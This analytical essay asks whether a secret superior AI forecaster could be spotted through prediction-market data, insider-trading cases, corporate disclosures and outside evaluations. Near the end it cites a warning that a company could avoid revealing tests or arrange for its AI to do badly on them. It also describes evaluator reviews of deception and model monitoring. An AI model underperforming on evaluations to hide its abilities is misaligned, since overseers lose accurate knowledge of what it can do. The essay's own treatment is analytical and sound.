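In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to separate likely insiders from other successful bettors. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) divided 12,355 wallets that had bet on long shots into four types. The 556 wallets it called "orcas" specialised in one or two subjects and won at least 75 per cent of their long shots. Of these, 152 were active in military markets, where they had won more than $8 million. According to the group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational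 security*, more than half of the orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account.

Orcas earned an average return of 132 per cent, while the large, frequent bettors and the bots both lost slightly on average. The comparison is partly circular, since a wallet must win most of its long shots to count as an orca. The definition would also exclude most superior forecasters. A system that won 40 per cent of its bets at 20 cents would double its money on average but fall far short of the required 75 per cent win rate. If it also bet on elections, storms and company earnings, its bets would be too varied to qualify.

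Around the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, orcas bet first and larger traders followed. The collective thinks the larger traders were watching the public ledger for signs of insiders and copying them. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, describes a tracking service with 24,000 users that says about 85 per cent of the trades it flags win. One bot that copies trades reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000.

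A superior forecaster on Polymarket would therefore have to expect copiers like the back-runners in Yang and Zhu's model, except that these copiers could see each wallet's trades separately. That would give the forecaster good reason to change wallets often. Copying also makes the skill test harder to interpret. If 20 accounts quickly copied one forecaster, all 21 might pass, although only one had made any forecasts.

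The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to trace the money behind the orcas, but often could follow it only as far as a company that pools thousands of customers' funds. The collective notes that only an investigator with the power to demand records could go further.

### The soldier and the Maduro raid

US investigators did identify one trader by name. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. On 23 April, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the raid, with using classified information to bet on it. It was the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors say he made 13 trades on Polymarket between 27 December and 2 January and gained $409,881, about 12 times the $33,934 he staked.

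Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, and one account's profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. The skill test classed all three as lucky winners because they had bet on too few events, but a separate rule for one-time accounts flagged them. The ledger could show that the bets were unusual, but investigators needed the owner's name and military role to show that he had seen the plan for the raid.

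Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to charges that include commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. He had asked the judge to dismiss the case, which prosecutors opposed in August. Jury selection took place in New York on 7 December (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026), and opening statements were due the next day (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, 2026). According to Tupikova (*Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026), the trial will also have to settle whether the contracts were swaps, a type of derivative covered by US commodities law.

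Mitts and Ofir note that contracts on wars and politics are unlikely to count as securities, so the usual insider-trading law may not apply to them. The US derivatives regulator has its own anti-fraud rule, but when Mitts and Ofir wrote, it had never used that rule against a prediction-market trader who contested the case. If the contracts fall outside these laws, regulators will have less power to demand traders' names and will be less likely to learn whether a remarkable account belongs to an insider or a forecaster.

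### A forecaster mistaken for a manipulator

The best-known example of a lawful forecaster on Polymarket is a French trader who called himself Théo. In October 2024, four accounts he controlled spent about $30 million on contracts that paid out if Trump won the US presidential election. The price of those contracts rose well above the roughly even odds that polls and statistical models gave Trump. Many commentators suspected that the buyer was trying to make Trump's campaign look stronger than it was.

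Polymarket investigated and said one French trader with a background in finance controlled the accounts, and it had found no sign of manipulation. After the election, Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* he had paid for private polls asking people whom they expected their neighbours to vote for. He believed some Trump supporters did not want to admit their own choice to a pollster. Later analysis of the ledger linked 11 accounts to him, with profits of about $85 million.

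Outsiders noticed Théo's trading in the public record within weeks, but most who commented on it got the reason wrong. Their suspicion of manipulation was understandable, because a manipulator and a confident forecaster would both keep buying as the price rose. The election result would not show which one Théo was, since a manipulator can also turn out to be right. Observers learned about the polls only because Théo chose to talk about them.

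His success is also weak evidence that he was a superior forecaster. He bet on the presidency, the national vote and several states, but one polling error would have affected all of these contracts. If the sign-randomisation test treated them as separate events, it could class him as skilled based on what was nearly a single bet.

### Bots and AI

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova that examined 222 million trades. Ordinary customers lost money even though they picked the winning side 51.3 per cent of the time. Automated traders earned $133 million while picking the winning side about half the time.

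The two results are compatible because profit depends on the price as well as the outcome. Someone who buys contracts at 97 cents just after good news will nearly always be right but earn almost nothing. Della Vedova found that the bots behaved more like market makers, who can earn the spread whatever the outcome, than like bettors, so their $133 million is not evidence of superior forecasting.

These results also do not show how much money AI makes on prediction markets. Della Vedova separated automated traders from ordinary customers, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective classed 760 of its long-shot wallets as bots, but neither category distinguishes a language model choosing trades from a simple program following a fixed rule. A person could also place an AI's bets by hand and look like an ordinary customer. The small Kalshi account that Gu and colleagues gave to Gemini is known to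 be AI-run because they announced it.

The owner of a secret forecaster may have little reason to use Polymarket. Théo made $85 million on one of the busiest prediction markets ever, but that is only about 2 per cent of the $3.7 billion a year that the imaginary forecaster with a 1 per cent edge could make from shares. An owner who wanted both large profits and secrecy would probably choose the stock market, so finding no extraordinary account on Polymarket would be weak evidence that no such forecaster exists.

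## If an outlier turned up, could it be identified as an AI forecaster?

An account with extraordinary results could belong to an AI forecaster, but also to an insider, a gifted team, a fraudster or someone lucky. To judge which is most likely, an investigator has to consider both how often each kind of trader produces such results and how common each kind is, and can combine the two with Bayes' rule.

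### A search through 10,000 accounts

Suppose an investigator can see the results of 10,000 accounts. One belongs to a secret AI forecaster, 20 to insiders, 100 to exceptionally skilled people and 5 to frauds who report invented profits. The other 9,874 owners have no skill. Nobody knows the true numbers, so these and the pass rates below are assumptions.

The investigator first picks out accounts whose returns have a t-statistic above 3, which an unskilled account reaches 0.135 per cent of the time. The investigator then checks whether fresh trades by these accounts succeed in unrelated markets, such as drug approvals, elections and harvests. Few insiders would pass this second test, because most know secrets about only one company or office, but frauds usually would pass, since they can invent profits in any market.

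| Owner | Accounts | Pass returns test | Expected number left | Pass breadth test | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecaster | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Insiders | 20 | 50% | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Exceptional people | 100 | 30% | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Frauds | 5 | 80% | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| No skill | 9,874 | 0.135% | 13.3 | 0.135% | 0.02 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 58.2 | | 7.1 |

The investigator can expect 58.2 accounts to remain after the returns test, and the AI makes up 0.9 of these, or about 1.5 per cent. The breadth test raises its share to about 10 per cent. An audit that checks whether the trades took place then removes the frauds, which raises the share to 0.72 / 3.94, or about 18 per cent. An investigator who accused one of the remaining accounts of being an AI would still probably be wrong. There is also a 28 per cent chance that the AI has already been eliminated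 by one of the tests.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way.

| Changed assumption | AI's share after the audit |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| There is only a 10% chance that a secret forecaster exists | 2% |
| Only 1% of exceptional people pass the breadth test | 58% |
| The breadth test reuses old trades, so 20% of lucky accounts pass | 11% |
| Another 20 accounts belong to teams with ordinary AI tools, which pass each test 60% of the time | 6% |

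To raise the probability from 18 to 90 per cent, the investigator would need a further test that the AI was about 40 times as likely to pass as the other remaining accounts.

### Which marks would point to an AI?

Success in many markets is useful evidence only if the markets require different knowledge. The London trading firm XTX Markets (2025) uses machine learning to forecast prices for more than 50,000 financial instruments, from shares to cryptocurrencies. Many of those forecasts could rely on similar patterns in prices and orders, so they may reflect a single skill. It is harder to explain by a single skill how one trader could correctly predict drug approvals, coalition governments and wheat harvests.

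Good calibration is another possible mark. A calibrated forecaster is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 per cent. Traders rarely publish their probabilities, but an investigator can sometimes infer them from the size of a bet. If a trader follows the Kelly criterion, then

implied probability = price + share of wealth staked × (1 − price).

In the earlier Kelly example, a 20 per cent stake at 50 cents implies a probability of 60 per cent. The investigator could collect all such bets and check whether about 60 per cent won. But the investigator would need to know the owner's total wealth, and many traders deliberately bet less than the Kelly amount.

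Calibration is most useful for telling a forecaster from an insider. A forecaster who buys contracts that it correctly believes have a 75 per cent chance of paying out has only a 0.3 per cent chance of winning 20 in a row, whereas someone who has seen the decisions in advance would win nearly all of them. But an insider with unreliable tips might also win 75 per cent of the time, and calibration wouldn't distinguish an AI from the best human forecasters, who are well calibrated too.

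An investigator can also look for links to people who knew secrets, as the SEC did in the Klyushin case. In the example, a search that exposed 80 per cent of the remaining insiders would raise the AI's share only from 18 to 19 per cent, because the breadth test has already removed nearly all insiders. Most of the remaining doubt is about exceptional people, who have no such links.

The investigator can also recalculate the account's profits as if each trade had happened an hour or a day later. This delay would eliminate most of the advantage of a firm that profits by reacting first to news, but a forecaster that had predicted the news weeks earlier would keep most of its advantage. The test therefore excludes fast traders, but it doesn't distinguish an AI from a human analyst who also predicts news well in advance.

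A team with ordinary AI tools could have all four marks. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that language models are now good enough at mathematics to plausibly help with trading research. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* describes it as almost certain that these models are already speeding up such research. Ten people with public AI models could study hundreds of subjects, make careful probability estimates, avoid secret information and trade slowly.

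To distinguish that team from a secret superior forecaster, the investigator could compare the account's trades with forecasts from the best public AI, as a rival fund might. Even if the account did consistently better, the cause could be private data or unusually good human judgement. The most convincing evidence would be the firm's dated records of its AI's forecasts before any person adjusted them, but market data do not include those records.

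### Forecasts that never reach a public market

The owner of a superior forecaster might hardly trade at all. It could invest in private companies, whose shares have no daily price and whose success may take years to become clear. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that Jane Street, a firm best known for trading, has also profited from rising valuations of its stakes in private companies. An outsider who saw only the firm's total profit could not tell how much came from better forecasts in public markets.

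Forecasts can also improve an owner's business decisions. Suppose an AI laboratory must choose between two designs for a data centre, and the right choice would save $2 billion. If the forecaster raises the laboratory's chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 75 per cent, its advice is worth $300 million on average. That is more than the cautious share trader in the earlier example would make in a year ($230 million), and the gain would not appear in any market data.

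Political decisions are another possible use. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a paper from the AI Futures Project, expects people with access to a secret AI as good as the best people at every mental task to ask it for advice about everything from office politics to national politics. A government or company that consulted an excellent forecaster might look unusually well run, but outsiders would struggle to measure this. If good decisions normally succeed 60 per cent of the time and the forecaster raises that to 75 per cent, an observer needs about 96 independent decisions for an expected t-statistic of 3, which takes almost a decade at ten major decisions a year.

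Even an owner that does trade may leave less evidence on exchanges in future. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), a set of slides published by the Bank of Canada, predicts that firms with the most computing power will increasingly trade privately with trusted counterparties, because trading on central venues risks revealing what they know.

### Could a company keep the system secret?

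If market data reveal nothing, outsiders have to rely on evidence from the organisation itself. Writers on AI disagree about how much would leak out. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company whose AI speeds up its own research until it surpasses people in every field, and rates a secret advance of this kind as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

The essay lists several reasons why secrecy might fail. Many employees would know, large data centres are visible from space, investors want to see products and revenue, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. According to the essay, though, a few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could monitor all of those workers' messages. A data centre running a powerful private AI also looks much like one running a public chatbot. The company could keep selling older models, and could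 raise more money by working with trading firms or competing with them.

Trading profits might not cover the cost of the advance described in the essay. The essay's middle estimate of that cost is $10 billion to $100 billion. The imaginary forecaster that makes $3.7 billion a year would take almost three years to earn the lower amount and 27 years to earn the higher, before tax. The company would probably still need investors, who would expect to know what they were paying for. But a system that only forecasts could be much cheaper to build, and its owner might need only a small team to trade on it. The objections based on size therefore apply less strongly to a secret forecaster than to the broader advance in the essay.

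One reader of the essay replied that the evidence so far mostly counts against secrecy, and that competition reduces the value of a secret lead because slightly worse AI systems are often cheap and good enough. The argument about competition is weaker for trading, where a small advantage in accuracy can decide which side of a trade makes money.

The AI Futures Project guesses that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after their systems first have it, and expects them to keep human-level AI secret for longer. Few trading records would stand out within three to nine months. An account needs a true Sharpe ratio of about 5.8 to reach an expected t-statistic of 5 in nine months, or 10 to reach it in three. A laboratory with a lower ratio could announce its AI before its trading record provided strong statistical evidence of skill.

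The project compares this secrecy with that of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid their work on the first atomic bombs from the US Congress but not from Soviet spies. The owner of an AI forecaster might likewise hide it from the public but not from a determined rival.

### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

An employee who announced that their company had a revolutionary AI might struggle to convince people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI and could dismiss another one as hype. Readers of the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need internal documents, correspondence or records of the system at work.

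Forecasting ability is easier to prove than most abilities, because anyone can check a prediction after the event. The whistleblower could give a journalist copies of the system's forecasts before the outcomes were known. The journalist could then check whether the outcomes the system favoured happened more often than market prices had implied. If each forecast corrected the price by 15 percentage points, as in the drug example, about 100 independent forecasts would give an expected *z* of 3. This would show that somebody had a superior forecaster or inside information, and internal records could help determine which.

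The whistleblower would have less legal support than someone who exposed a crime. The SEC rewards information about violations of securities law, so it would not pay for a report of lawful forecasting. An employee who had signed a confidentiality agreement might therefore take a large personal risk by revealing a trade secret.

### Links between AI developers and trading firms

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, once tried to use AI for trading. According to people familiar with the work, it began talks with the asset manager BlackRock in 2015 about a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later continued alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but markets proved difficult to predict and DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had other priorities. The project gradually ended, and Google has declined to comment on it.

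The public did not learn about this work until November 2025, about ten years after the talks began. The case is good evidence that an AI laboratory can keep a trading project out of the news for a long time. It is weaker evidence that a successful project could stay secret, because rivals, investors and staff would have had more reason to talk about a system that made billions.

Company accounts might not have revealed a successful project either. DeepMind reported more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of its parent company, Alphabet. A trading business could similarly pay a laboratory in the same group, and the accounts might show the payment without the reason for it. Tax authorities can ask for more detail, as they did in Medallion's case, but they normally keep tax returns confidential and have little reason to ask how a firm makes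 its forecasts.

The link between AI and trading is much more open at High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to predict markets. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). According to Caixin Global (2025), Chinese fund founders see AI research as a natural next step because it needs the same mathematics and computing power as their trading. Liang discussed his plans for language models in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), well before DeepSeek became famous.

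High-Flyer's results would not have singled it out as the owner of a leading AI developer. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), its funds gained an average of 56.6 per cent in 2025, while Lingjun, another large Chinese quantitative firm, gained more than 70 per cent. High-Flyer's main funds hold shares and do not short them. Chinese quantitative funds of that type gained 35 per cent on average, so much of High-Flyer's return probably came from the rising market. The funds run by its chief executive had a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8, the best among the large firms in the ranking. But one year at that ratio gives a t-statistic of only about 2.8, which is below the threshold for the first test in the example.

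Large trading firms in Europe and the US also spend heavily on computing. XTX Markets had more than 25,000 AI chips in January 2025, when it announced plans to invest over €1 billion in data centres in Finland. Outsiders can also learn about the project from its suppliers. *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets* (2025), by Castrén & Snellman, a law firm that advised the builder, values the first construction contract at about €100 million. In April 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to its AI cloud. A CoreWeave sales executive said Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", although CoreWeave has a commercial interest in praising such a large customer.

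These purchases show that a firm takes AI seriously, but not how accurate its AI's forecasts are. Suppose the secret forecaster's owner certainly has a large computing cluster. If only one in five of the other remaining candidates has one, finding a cluster raises the probability of an AI forecaster from 18 to about 53 per cent. If four in five have one, the probability rises only to 22 per cent. The purchases therefore become weaker evidence as more trading firms buy AI chips.

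Computing power does not guarantee good forecasts either. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* says that useful patterns in market data are very faint compared with the noise, and warns that a powerful AI can confidently learn patterns that occurred by chance. XTX Markets benefits if potential competitors believe that trading is difficult and expensive, but its warning fits the poor results of the AI trading tests described earlier.

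Recruitment is a similarly weak clue. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment* (October 2026) describes staff moving in both directions between trading firms and AI laboratories. Researchers have left Hudson River Trading for OpenAI and Two Sigma for Anthropic, while former DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Trading firms offer new machine-learning PhDs up to $800,000 in their first year. An AI laboratory that hired several traders might be preparing to trade, or it might just want good engineers.

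### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Some AI companies now let outsiders examine systems that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. An evaluator with such access would have a better chance than any market regulator of finding a secret forecaster inside the company.

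The evaluator might not be able to explain the discovery publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether those conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Under similar terms, an evaluator might be able to warn the public that a company had an unusually powerful system without describing what it could do.

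Evaluators may also have no reason to look at forecasting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations would study how its models behave and how it controls and monitors them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these studies, a six-week review of tests for problems such as deception. The review's stated scope does not include trading or forecasting.

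Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme was too restricted (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Internal messages would be especially useful in a search for a forecaster, because staff might discuss its trades there but never mention them in a safety test.

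### What would more disclosure add?

The AI Futures Project proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models that companies use internally. It also proposes that companies publish their best internal test results once their systems reach certain scores. Those results could include a forecasting test such as ForecastBench. If a company's private system scored 85 on a scale where superforecasters score 68.9, outsiders would learn about the system directly instead of inferring its existence from prices.

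Such a rule would depend on companies testing their strongest system and reporting the result honestly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* warns that a company could avoid running revealing tests or arrange for its AI to do badly on them. Disclosure could also help malicious users and foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk but thinks companies and governments exaggerate it, because foreign spies would probably learn much of the information anyway.

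Regulators could instead require trading firms to disclose confidentially which AI systems make their decisions and how accurate those systems are. Even European transaction reports do not include this information. If the investigator in the example could use such a register to rule out 80 per cent of the exceptional people, the AI's share would rise from 18 to about 47 per cent. A dishonest owner could still describe its forecaster as an ordinary trading program, so regulators would need the power to inspect it. They could then ask the system a few hundred new questions and compare its answers with market prices, without publishing any of the firm's trades.

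Publishing every account's trades would let far more people search for an outlier, but it would also let others copy lawful traders. In the model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine, exact disclosure costs an informed trader about a fifth of its profit. Firms that expected to profit less from their research would have less reason to pay for it. Replacing names with codes would not fully protect them, because a rival that recognised one of a firm's trades could use the code to find the rest.

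A confidential search by regulators avoids some of this harm but still intrudes on many innocent people. In the example, the returns test flags about 58 accounts, and at least 57 of them do not belong to the AI. Even the AI's owner may have broken no law, so regulators would need a reason other than suspected crime to demand the owner's records. Applying the rules only to AI companies would protect the privacy of more traders, but it would miss a forecaster built inside a trading firm.
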